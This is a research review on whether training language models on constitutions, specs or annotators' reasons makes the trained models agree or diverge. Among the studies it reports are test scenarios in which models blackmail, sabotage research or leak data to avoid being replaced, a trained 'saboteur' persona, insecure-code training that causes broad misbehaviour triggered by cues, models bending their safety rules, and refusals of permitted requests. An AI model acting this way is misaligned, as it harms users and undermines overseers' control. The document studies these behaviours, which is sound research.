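Neither model leaned further left or right. The public model matched every political group's opinions slightly less well, probably because it more often declined to take sides. Raters slightly preferred the company's model on harmlessness, by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons.

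The models' written answers differed more. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. When a user complained about a shopper with too many items in the express checkout line, the public model suggested assuming good intentions, and the other declined to judge. The researchers wrote many of these prompts to bring out differences, so such contrasts would be rarer in ordinary use.

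### Constitutions from people who disagree

No published study appears to have trained models on constitutions written by groups with opposing views and then compared the models' verdicts. The closest studies vary either the principles or the people.

*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) fine-tunes Mistral-7B on four constitutions, based on consequentialism (judging acts by their results), deontology (judging acts by duties), virtues and subordination. The design is useful for studying opposed principles, but the constitutions represent ethical positions rather than the reasons of actual annotators.

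*Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned models on material ranging from progressive to conservative. The models' results on two political tests barely differed before training but differed clearly afterwards, and telling the models which ideology to adopt added little. So copies of one model can learn opposing politics if the training material is partisan enough.

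Ordinary people's ratings have produced smaller differences. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected 27,375 ratings of chatbot answers from 1,095 Americans and Germans and trained separate models on ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings improved 5.0 percentage points more on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. The gap was 4.7 points between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings, and 3.4 points on toxicity between those trained on women's and men's.

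Ali and colleagues trained these models on verdicts alone, so their results cover only one side of the comparison between verdicts and reasons. Members of each group also disagreed a great deal with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44 on toxicity). A group's model averages over those disagreements, so models of individual people might differ more.

### Shared values, weak tests or a dominant base model?

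Huang and colleagues' models, trained on different constitutions, got similar scores partly because the constitutions overlap and a filter removed divisive statements. Agreement between constitutions can't explain the similar scores of Bell and colleagues' models, because one of their constitutions covers harm and the other doesn't.

The benchmarks are a better explanation. MMLU measures knowledge, which training on a constitution should change little, so models can score nearly the same on it and still differ in other ways. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three models on eleven constitutions, each describing a different character. One extreme example was a saboteur who hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 74.1% on MMLU before training and 73.5% as the saboteur, but its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats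 common falsehoods, fell from 54.7% to 35.6%.

Even a relevant test can fail to show differences between models if they all score near the top or bottom of its range. Both of Bell and colleagues' models were right on only about 8% of BBQ's ambiguous questions, where the text doesn't contain enough information to answer. *MedConstBench* (2026), which tests ten models under four constitutions on medical ethics, found that scores for doing good to the patient were already high and hardly moved, while scores for autonomy and justice changed most. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) found that models aligned with particular demographic groups changed how much they flattered or deferred to users, which tests of matching opinions don't measure.

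The possibility that the base model dominates is harder to rule out. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance at following the reversed constitutions that GPT-4o could follow, so some models can't easily act on principles that conflict with their earlier training. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 for advice on 55 contested topics, posing as a user from each of twelve countries. The framing of the advice changed a little, but the positions behind it didn't. The model's values are evidently firmly fixed, but the study can't separate the constitution's influence from that of pretraining, because the same culture may have shaped both.

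Maiya and colleagues have the best evidence that the base model doesn't always determine the trained model's traits. They measured which of about 150 traits, such as "methodical" or "supportive", each model preferred to express. Before training, the rankings of the three base models had an average correlation of 0.44. After all three were trained on the same constitution, written for a loving character, the average was 0.87. Some of that convergence may come from imitation, since a single teacher model wrote the answers that all three learned from. The same teacher model also judged the traits.

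Maiya and colleagues point out that their training changes a model's manner more than the content of its answers. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama all refused, each in its own style. As with Chen and colleagues' adapters, models can give the same verdict even when they are easy to tell apart.

The base model probably matters most where a constitution leaves the decision open. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had six language models apply the same principles to the same pairs of answers. When two models both marked a principle as relevant, they chose the same answer about 73% of the time. A single model repeating the task made the same choice 81% of the time. Subtracting the first rate from the second, as with the annotator gap, leaves about 8 points of disagreement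 due to models interpreting the principles' wording differently.

A list of principles also doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. Clifford and colleagues found that a language model that read the whole constitution agreed with a majority vote among the constitution's principles on only 73% of pairs. Huang and colleagues likewise left such trade-offs to the model. If two annotators value both honesty and kindness but rank them differently, constitutions that only list the two values would be identical, and copies of one base model would resolve the conflict the same way.

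Weak tests therefore explain most of the similarity reported so far. Base models may explain more of the similarity on hard cases, where principles are vague or conflict and annotators disagree.

### How minority reasons disappear

A pooled constitution can make people look more alike than they are, because each step in building it tends to remove unusual reasons. Suppose a cluster contains 90 principles about being polite and ten about being polite except when a blunt warning could prevent harm. The five principles nearest the centre will probably all lack the exception, so it won't be in the text that the language model summarises.

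Even if the exception did get through, the summary might omit it. Bell and colleagues instruct the model to capture the general idea and leave out contextual details, and an exception is a contextual detail. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on public opinions and found that their summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) adds that such summaries depend on the order in which a model reads the opinions.

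The inverse method picks one principle at random to represent each cluster. The exception has a 10% chance of being picked, and if it is, the constitution loses the plain version found in the other 90 principles. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) criticises the method for letting odd, overly specific principles represent a whole cluster, and proposes keeping the most central one. That makes the constitution more representative of the majority, but it always removes the exception.

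The scoring also penalizes principles that seldom apply. Under Bell and colleagues' formula, a principle that is relevant to ten pairs and right about all of them scores 10/19, or 53%. A principle that is relevant to 200 pairs and right about 130 scores 130/209, or 62%, so it ranks higher even though it is less accurate.

The method can also discard common minority views, because it scores each principle against everyone's choices. Findeis and colleagues had 30 choices from the group that seemed to want concise answers and 80 from the group that seemed to want detail. If someone pooled them and every choice depended only on length, "be concise" would be right for 30 of 110 pairs (27%) and "give more detail" for 80 (73%). The method would discard the first principle, although it describes one group's choices perfectly, and a model trained on the result would give both groups long answers.

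Bell and colleagues' clustering of the PRISM statements gives uncommon statements some protection, since as few as three similar ones can form a cluster. But only five principles from PRISM reached the final constitution, and the ranking favoured clusters whose members closely agreed.

Writing a separate constitution for each annotator would keep that person's principles from competing with other people's choices. It would still miss some rare principles, because a rule that matters in one case out of a hundred is unlikely to affect any of the nine or twelve choices that Findeis and colleagues had for each user. Annotators could state such a rule in their reasons even if it had never decided a case, but only if they were asked about more than the example in front of them.

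## What changes when a model is taught the reasons behind its rules?

A constitution can list principles, and it can also explain why they matter. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested what the explanations add. Their method takes its name from "model spec", another term for a constitution, and has three stages:

1. **Pretraining.** The model learns from ordinary text.
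2. **Midtraining.** The model trains on a varied collection of synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.
3. **Fine-tuning.** The model trains on examples of an assistant behaving as the spec requires.

The examples in the third stage usually fit several principles. The documents give the model one of those principles before it sees any examples.

### One set of cheese preferences, two values

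Li and colleagues used this method to teach two copies of Llama 3.1-8B different lessons from identical examples. The examples were chats in which an assistant said which cheeses it preferred, such as cream cheese over Brie. An assistant might have these preferences because cream cheese is cheap and easy to find, because it is American, or just because of the taste.

The researchers wrote one spec that based the preferences on affordability and another that based them on American identity. Each copy trained on documents about a different spec, and then both trained on the same chats.

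The copies then answered questions unrelated to cheese. The affordability copy consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The other copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed these values less strongly.

Two annotators who liked the same cheeses for different reasons would give identical verdicts, so models trained only on those verdicts would not differ by annotator. In this experiment, training on the reasons made the models less alike by adding a difference that wasn't in the verdicts.

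However, the reasons came in separate documents and not from annotators explaining their choices. The documents might also have taught the two values directly, with the cheese chats adding little. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, checked this by repeating the experiment as closely as they could on six models. For each value, they calculated

$$T(\text{documents, chats}) - T(\text{chats only}) - T(\text{documents only}) + T(\text{neither})$$

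where $T$ is how strongly a model shows the value. The result is positive if the chats bring out more of the value in a model that has read the documents than in one that hasn't.

| Model | Affordability | American identity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | 0.160 |
| Gemma | 0.115 | 0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | 0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | 0.020 |
| Nemo | 0.199 | 0.010 |
| Granite | 0.084 | 0.062 |

Seven of the twelve results are positive by more than the margin of error, though one barely exceeds it. Nemo had the strongest result for affordability but showed no clear effect for American identity, and Llama showed the reverse. OLMo, Qwen and Nemo gave stronger pro-American answers when trained on the documents about American identity without the cheese chats than with them. Each result comes from a single training run.

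The documents clearly changed the models' values, but only sometimes changed what the models learned from the cheese preferences. Either change makes the models differ, but only the second shows that a reason can change what a model learns from a verdict.

### Two reasons for the same assignment

Baines and colleagues also designed their own experiment, which separates verdicts from reasons more cleanly. The model works as a dispatcher in an invented sea-trading world and chooses a crew for each voyage. It could choose the cheapest crew, or it could follow a charter that never mentions cost. The charter requires a crew to be skilled enough, to have made fewer than three voyages that week and to have any specialty the voyage requires. Among the crews that qualify, priority goes to the one with the fewest voyages that year, and further rules break ties.

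The researchers trained three copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model. The first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, the second on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and the third on unrelated text. All three then trained on the same 8,192 example assignments. In the main version, the cheapest crew was always the correct one under the charter, so the examples fitted both motives. The researchers then tested the models on voyages where the cheapest crew was not the correct one under the charter.

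| Example assignments | Charter's crew chosen, charter documents | Charter's crew chosen, unrelated text | Charter's crew chosen, profit documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fit both motives | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 2% favour the charter over profit | 92% | 77% | 38% |
| 2% favour profit over the charter | 13% | 5% | 0% |
| All favour the charter over profit | 98% | 98% | 92% |

In the second and third rows, some copies gave a number of unusable answers, including 38% of those behind the figure of 0%.

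When the training examples fitted both motives, the charter copy and the profit copy must have chosen different crews on at least 85% of the test voyages (90 − 5), even though they had learned from identical verdicts. As in the invented example with seven rules, the reasons seem to have created differences between models that would otherwise have shared a default. The test voyages were all chosen to bring out the difference, so the two copies would disagree less often on ordinary ones.

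The other rows show how few verdicts it can take to outweigh reasons. Changing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) to favour profit cut the charter copy's rate from 90% to 13%. Verdicts had an even stronger effect on the smaller Gemma 3 27B. Its charter and profit copies were 63 points apart after training on the ambiguous examples, 13 points apart when 2% of the examples favoured the charter, and 2 points apart when 2% favoured profit.

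Real annotators' labels usually include many cases that reveal how the annotators differ. Two VariErr annotators gave different labels to more than a third of the items they both labeled, so models trained on those labels already have much of the information that distinguishes the two annotators. Reasons should therefore add less than they did in the top row. The comparison isn't exact, because some of the 2% examples contradicted the documents, while an annotator's labels and reasons normally support each other.

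When the documents and examples agreed, the documents helped the models apply parts of the charter that the examples never used. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the examples. On voyages that depended on those clauses, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. If annotators' reasons work similarly, they should affect a model most on cases unlike the ones the annotators labelled.

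Some of this influence came from verdicts in the documents. About half of the documents included worked examples in which a dispatcher applied the charter to particular crews. The full set of documents raised the rate at which Gemma 3 12B chose the charter's crew from 22% to 65%. When the researchers replaced the worked examples with general descriptions, the rate reached only 37%, so about two-thirds of the gain depended on the worked examples.

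A model can also keep its stated principles after it stops acting on them. The GLM copy that had switched to the cheapest crews retained its knowledge of the charter's clauses and endorsed rules over profit about as often as the copy that followed the charter. A researcher who compared only the two copies' descriptions of their principles would have concluded that the copies were alike.

Further training can remove the differences too. Baines and colleagues replaced the example assignments with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous voyages. When Gemma 4 26B answered without reasoning first, the charter copy chose the charter's crew only 8 points more often than a copy that had read unrelated text, and both usually chose the cheaper crew. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* similarly found that the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after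 the model was trained to reason.

### Bare rules, explained rules and subrules

Li and colleagues also tried midtraining on a safety problem. In their test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data or endangering an employee. Their spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model should distrust its own arguments that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were conversations with a single question and answer, very unlike the test.

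Baines and colleagues later re-tested the models that Li and colleagues had released.

| Training | Misaligned, Qwen2.5-32B | Re-test | Misaligned, Qwen3-32B | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Fine-tuning on examples with reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same fine-tuning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The improvement in Qwen2.5 was large and held up well. For Qwen3, adding the documents lowered the rate by 7 points in the original test but by only 3 in the re-test. Fine-tuning on enough examples with reasoning brought Qwen3's rate close to zero even without the documents. The documents mostly reduced the number of examples needed to reach the same result, by a factor of about 40 for Qwen2.5 and about 10 for Qwen3 when the examples included reasoning.

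This is the kind of saving that learning theory predicts when reasons rule out wrong interpretations, but the comparison doesn't isolate reasons. The fine-tuning examples contained reasoning as well, and the documents added 41 million tokens of training. A separate experiment with three specs controls for the amount of training. All three specs had the same five core rules:

- The first stated the rules without explaining them.
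- The second explained the values and motives behind each rule.
- The third divided each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second.

Both longer specs reduced misalignment compared with the bare rules, so extra detail helped even when it didn't explain why the rules existed. Explanations had a clearer advantage in preventing what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action.

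| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

A model taught only the rule "protect the company's data" could read it as permission to lock out the person about to replace the model (an invented example). Explaining the reason for the rule makes that reading harder to defend. If two models would have misread the bare rule in different ways, the explanation could make them more alike.

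The experiment didn't measure whether the models became more alike. Li and colleagues trained each model with four random seeds and plotted the standard error of the average. With four runs, the standard deviation between runs is twice the standard error, but that only shows how much the overall rate of misbehavior varied. Two runs could each misbehave in 5% of scenarios and have none of those scenarios in common.

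### Right actions and the reasoning behind them

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It took the harmful option 22% of the time on average.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant in similar situations declining the harmful option. This was close to training on the test, yet the rate fell only to 15%. They then produced new examples by giving the assistant extra instructions, such as to acknowledge uncertainty and respect human decisions, and removed those instructions before training. In the new examples, the assistant still declined but was more likely to discuss its ethics and values. Training on these examples lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens lowered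 it to about 1%.

A much smaller dataset of 3 million tokens did equally well, even though its examples looked very different from the test. In these examples, a user faces the ethical problem and the assistant gives advice. The researchers made the dataset in six steps:

1. They divided Anthropic's constitution into sections.
2. They generated situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
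3. Claude drafted the user's message.
4. Claude reviewed and improved the message.
5. Claude answered it, with instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated system should be allowed to affect without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure and explains that the decision requires people who know the grid. It suggests speeding up approval procedures and limiting automatic responses to steps that are easy to reverse.

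Leaving out step 4 made little difference (the rate was 2%), but leaving out step 6 raised the rate to 19%, barely better than no training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions, and that the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning.

Their results also fit a broader explanation, that better answers make better training data. The rewrite could change an answer's advice, tone and clarity as well as its reasons. In the power grid example, the assistant's advice keeps people in charge of the important decisions, so the model could learn that preference from the advice alone.

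The first comparison has the same weakness. In one of the examples that Claude wrote without extra instructions, the assistant did give reasons for refusing to sabotage a competing system, saying this would "compromise my integrity" and might create unpredictable risks. So the two datasets differed in how much and how well the assistant reasoned, and probably in other ways too. Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting examples with a preference model, which scores the quality of answers, and this worked even worse than only checking that the assistant had declined. But they think the preference model judged behaviour poorly in these situations, so that result doesn't rule out response quality as an explanation.

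"Reasoning" in this study means the explanation the assistant gives the user. The researchers switched off the model's separate chain of thought, so the study's examples are more like annotators' written rationales than the examples in most studies of reasoning are. However, Claude wrote and rewrote all the answers, so the explanations are more uniform than a set written by many human annotators would be.

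The study didn't compare the verdicts of separately trained models, but with such low rates, they could rarely disagree. Two models that each take the harmful option 15% of the time could differ on up to 30% of cases, compared with up to 2% if each takes it 1% of the time. The models converge on an answer the developer had already chosen, and there were no dissenting annotators whose views might have survived training.

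Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another, the benefit of documents about the constitution persisted through reinforcement learning, unlike the effects in the experiments by Baines and colleagues and OpenAI. One likely reason is that the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Even then, a model could give different answers when asked what Claude believed and what it believed itself, so some of what it had learned was evidently knowledge about a character it didn't fully identify with.

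### The same code for a different purpose

A stated purpose can also change what a model learns from identical output. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without warning the user, who hadn't asked for it. The model then behaved badly in unrelated conversations, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. In a control experiment, the user in the training data asked for insecure code for educational purposes, and the resulting models didn't show the broader misbehaviour in the original tests.

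What the models learned therefore depended on the purpose of the code as well as the code itself. They generalised differently depending on whether a security flaw was written for a class, which is helpful, or hidden in a customer's program, which is malicious.

A later study, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), found that the effect was less complete than it first appeared. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version showed significant misbehaviour when the test prompts contained cues from training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a similar result. When the sentence "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" was added to the prompt, the model misbehaved a small fraction of the time, although the sentence contains no harmful request and the original model behaved well when given it.

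The model may have learned to behave differently in an educational setting, instead of learning that the code's purpose made it acceptable. The reason would then act partly as a trigger. Similarly, a model trained on annotators' rationales could learn to apply an annotator's rule only in contexts that resemble the training data.

Ordinary test questions can miss this. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations seemed safe. GPT-4o misbehaved in under 0.4% of its answers even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, but the rate was 25% when the prompt asked it to format the answer as Python code. Two models could therefore agree on almost every standard question and still disagree often on questions that resemble one model's training data.

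The control experiment doesn't directly test rationales, because the purpose came from the user's request and not from an explanation of the answer. A purpose in the request can also change which answer is right, whereas an annotator's reason usually explains a verdict without changing the case.

### Do shared principles give shared verdicts?

If teaching models reasons makes them more alike by giving them the same principles, models with the same principles should reach the same verdicts. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's earlier constitution. Five models judged whether chatbot answers in real conversations complied with each rule.

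For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of them, this happened in more than 85%. One rule required a response to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other required it to show a desire only for humanity's benefit. When one of five judges dissents, six of the ten possible pairs still agree, and a closer split leaves fewer. For those two rules, then, a randomly chosen pair of models would agree at most

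$$0.15 \times 1 + 0.85 \times 0.6 = 66\%$$

of the time. The models came from three developers, so some of this disagreement reflects different training. Copies of one pretrained model would probably agree more often.

He and colleagues gave the judges twelve different instructions for interpreting the five most disputed rules, such as reading them narrowly, according to their exact words, or broadly, according to their purpose. Disagreement was usually at or near its highest when the judges had no instruction. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement on some rules, but only a few did on others.

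The researchers also had a model reword five rules to reduce disagreement. For this test, one judge model applied each rule under all twelve instructions. The researchers measured the spread of its verdicts by entropy, which here runs from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split.

| Original requirement (shortened) | Reworded requirement (shortened) | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
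| Oppose torture and cruelty | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy and other personal rights | Don't infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

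Most of the seven people who checked these revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. But the revisions may have reduced disagreement mainly by making easy cases easier to judge. A pasta recipe doesn't oppose torture, so whether it complies with the original first rule is debatable, but it clearly complies with the new one. It also clearly doesn't prioritise reducing global risks. If nearly every answer passes a rule, or nearly every answer fails, entropy will be low however the judges treat the hard cases. As with raw agreement, correcting for chance would show how much of the improvement remains.

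A full spec might resolve more of these disputes than a single sentence. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three models OpenAI's complete published spec and asked them whether 5,000 answers by OpenAI's models complied with it. Many of the answers were to requests designed to make two values conflict. The kappas in the table are estimated from how often each model found a problem.

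| Judges | Agreement | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% | 0.34 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 0.44 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 0.50 |

Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.42 across all three judges. Pairs of human annotators in VariErr scored between 0.31 and 0.41 on a different task, so even with a long, shared statement of principles, these models agreed only about as well as people who often disagree.

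The judges' explanations show why they disagreed. One user wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot supplied one. Both judges relied on the spec's commitment to accuracy, but o3 accepted the answer because it contained no false statements, while Claude rejected it because leaving out established theories made it less factual.

In another case, a user asked the chatbot to retell a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis. The chatbot declined. Gemini approved of the refusal, citing a passage that lets a conscientious employee push back against a request, while Claude objected, citing one that lets users transform their own material. The judges had the same text but prioritized different parts of it. Explaining each principle separately wouldn't necessarily settle such a case, because there are good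 reasons for both.

Models trained to follow the same spec can also behave differently. Zhang and colleagues generated more than 410,000 requests involving conflicts between values and found 26,295 distinct ones on which five OpenAI models diverged strongly. They searched for such cases, and the models differed in size and training, so this isn't an estimate of how often copies of one model would disagree.

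The judges found that all five models broke the spec on 9.7% of the requests that divided them most, compared with 0.7% of those that divided them least. Some of the most divisive requests exposed contradictions in the spec. For example, refusing a request for potentially dangerous information could break the instruction to assume good intentions, while answering it could break a safety rule.

The models sometimes departed from the spec in the same way. All of the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues point out that the spec tells models to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, and includes a similar example in which the model should help a tobacco company without moralising. The spec also requires factual accuracy, so the refusal is defensible. The models' shared training probably explains why they all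 resolved this conflict the same way, since the text alone doesn't.

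## What experiment would isolate the effect of the reasons?

The missing experiment would hold each annotator's verdicts fixed, change only the text that accompanies them, and count how often the resulting models disagree on new cases. Comparing models trained with and without rationales isn't enough, because adding a rationale changes several things at once. It makes each example longer, adds words related to the item, shows how the annotator writes and, ideally, gives the annotator's reason. Researchers would need versions of the training data that vary these separately to find out which of them matter.

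### Five versions of one annotator's data

Suppose annotators A and B both remove a post that contains a threat and some swearing. In this invented example, A's models learn from one of five versions of A's data:

| Version | What the model learns to write for this post |
|---|---|
| Labels only | Remove |
| Own reasons | Remove. It threatens another user. |
| Shuffled reasons | Remove. He's calling her stupid. |
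| Another annotator's reasons | Remove. Nobody should swear at a child like that. |
| Rewritten reasons | Remove. The post contains a threat against another user. |

The verdict is the same in every version. The shuffled reason is one that A gave for removing a different post, so it has A's vocabulary and typical length but doesn't fit this post. The borrowed reason fits both the post and the verdict, but B wrote it. In the last version, one language model rewrites every annotator's reasons, which should remove personal style but keep the content.

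The experiment would then have four steps:

1. Choose at least four annotators who labelled and explained the same items, and build the five versions for each annotator.
2. Train ten adapters on each version, all from one base model, changing only the random seed. Four annotators would require 200 adapters. If each took half an hour, that would be 100 hours on one graphics processor.
3. Give every adapter the same new items and record only the label it finds most probable.
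4. For each version, compute within-annotator disagreement, cross-annotator disagreement and the annotator gap.

During training, the label should come before the reason. The adapters can then give a verdict without first writing an explanation, so any difference in verdicts must come from what they learned rather than from reasoning during the test. The label and the reason should also have equal weight in the loss, as in Shi and colleagues' successful method, so that long reasons don't outweigh the labels.

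Two adapters trained on the same annotator's data always have different seeds. Adapters compared across annotators should also have different seeds, because a shared seed gives both the same starting weights and could make them agree more. That leaves 45 pairs of adapters for each annotator and 90 for each pair of annotators.

If only one annotator chose a label, no other annotator's reason can be borrowed for it. Judging by how the votes split in VariErr, this affects about 9% of labels. Dropping them would make the annotators look more alike than they are, because these are the cases where one annotator disagrees with everyone else. It would be better to keep these labels without a reason, and to remove the reasons from the same labels in a second copy of the own-reasons version so that the comparison is fair.

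### What each hypothesis predicts

The table gives invented annotator gaps, in percentage points, for five possible results. Only the pattern in each row matters.

| What makes the difference | Labels only | Own reasons | Shuffled | Another annotator's | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra text steadies training | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Reasons reveal each annotator's rule | 18 | 25 | 18 | 15 | 25 |
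| Reasons give annotators common ground | 18 | 10 | 18 | 10 | 10 |
| Writing habits affect verdicts | 18 | 25 | 25 | 18 | 18 |
| The rewriting model passes on its own habits | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 10 |

In the first row, extra text makes all the models agree more often, but the gap doesn't change. In the second, borrowed reasons pull A's models towards other people's rules, which could make the gap smaller than with labels alone. The third row is the clearest evidence for convergence, because reasons narrow the gap when they fit the item, whoever wrote them, but not when they come from a different item.

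A narrower gap could also mean that the adapters learned less about their annotators' verdicts. To rule this out, researchers would check how often each adapter matches its own annotator on items that annotator labeled. If the gap narrows and matches also become rarer, training on the reasons has probably made the adapters learn less from the labels.

Real results may well combine several rows, so the most informative comparison is between own reasons and shuffled reasons, which match in length, vocabulary and author.

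### Random words can help too

A shuffled version is needed because text can improve training without explaining anything. Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B to rate conversations, for example by how natural the replies sounded. Other language models had supplied the ratings and explanations for 10,000 training conversations. In some versions, the researchers replaced the explanations with random words. Averaging their published errors over seven test sets gives the following results:

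| Text accompanying the rating | Average squared error | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0179 | 0% |
| Random dictionary words | 0.0168 | 21% |
| Random words from any explanation | 0.0154 | 45% |
| Random words from explanations of the same rating | 0.0150 | 53% |
| Real explanations | 0.0124 | 100% |

Random words therefore produced about half of the benefit of explanations. If the experiment had compared only labels and real explanations, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the reasoning. Shah and colleagues suggest that random words act as a kind of noise that prevents overfitting. They measured errors, not agreement between models, but less overfitting could also make separately trained models more alike.

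Random words helped slightly more when they came from explanations of the same rating, probably because words such as "robotic" are associated with certain ratings. Shuffling reasons only among items with the same verdict preserves this link between words and verdicts, so comparing shuffled reasons with each item's own reasons tests whether it matters that a reason fits its item. A second shuffle that ignores verdicts would show how much the link contributes.

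In the same study, explanations cut to 25 to 50 words worked about as well as full ones, but VariErr's explanations are shorter than that, and some of its annotators write more than others. Shuffling each annotator's reasons separately keeps these differences, so they can't explain a difference between the two versions.

### Reasoning about the wrong problem

Detailed reasoning can help a model even when it belongs to a different problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Some models learned only the solutions. Others learned to write out the steps of a standard search algorithm before the solution, with the steps taken either from the same maze or from a different one. After training on 500,000 mazes, models solved 10.0% of new mazes of the same type when trained on solutions only, 79.9% when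 trained with the right steps, and 83.3% when trained with steps from other mazes.

In one test, models trained on another type of maze showed an even larger difference, solving 62.1% after learning the right steps and 95.4% after learning the wrong ones. Models trained on the wrong steps still did better when the researchers changed the starting weights or shuffled the steps differently. The models evidently benefited from writing something in a consistent format before the answer, whether or not it described the maze they were solving.

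The result is less striking for a pretrained model, which is the case that matters here. When Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 mazes, the wrong steps usually did no better than solutions alone:

| Type of maze | Solutions only | Right steps | Steps from other mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
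| Open caves | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |

They describe these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, but the comparison with solutions alone gave the opposite result. On mazes with long corridors, the right steps helped a great deal and the wrong ones didn't help at all. In the open caves, both kinds of steps made the model worse. Shuffled reasons might therefore do little for adapters trained from a pretrained model. All these models wrote their steps before answering, whereas the proposed adapters would give only a verdict.

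Training a pretrained model on altered solutions to mathematics problems shows which features of reasoning it picks up. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), training a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,618 long worked solutions raised its average score on four benchmarks from 56.7% to 66.3%. Solutions with wrong final answers still raised it to 63.1%, and solutions with 70% of their digits replaced at random raised it to 62.0%. But when all the steps in the solutions were put in random order, the trained model scored 56.1%, no better than before training.

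The model learned mostly from how the solutions were organised, and it still learned when their content contained many errors. This is compatible with the maze results, because steps borrowed from another maze are still in a sensible order. The shuffled version should therefore move whole reasons between items. Scrambling the words inside each reason would destroy its structure as well as its relevance, and the experiment couldn't separate the two effects.

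The borrowed text should also come from the same task. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) put mismatched explanations into prompts and found that those from the same kind of task had mixed effects, while those from a different kind consistently did harm. A reason taken from film reviews could therefore make hate speech models worse simply because it comes from a different task.

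### One author for everyone's reasons

Rewriting removes differences in style but gives all the reasons the same author. Experiments on *subliminal learning* suggest that a model's text can pass on traits it never mentions. In the original 2025 study by Cloud and colleagues, a model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. After training on those numbers, a copy of the model named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

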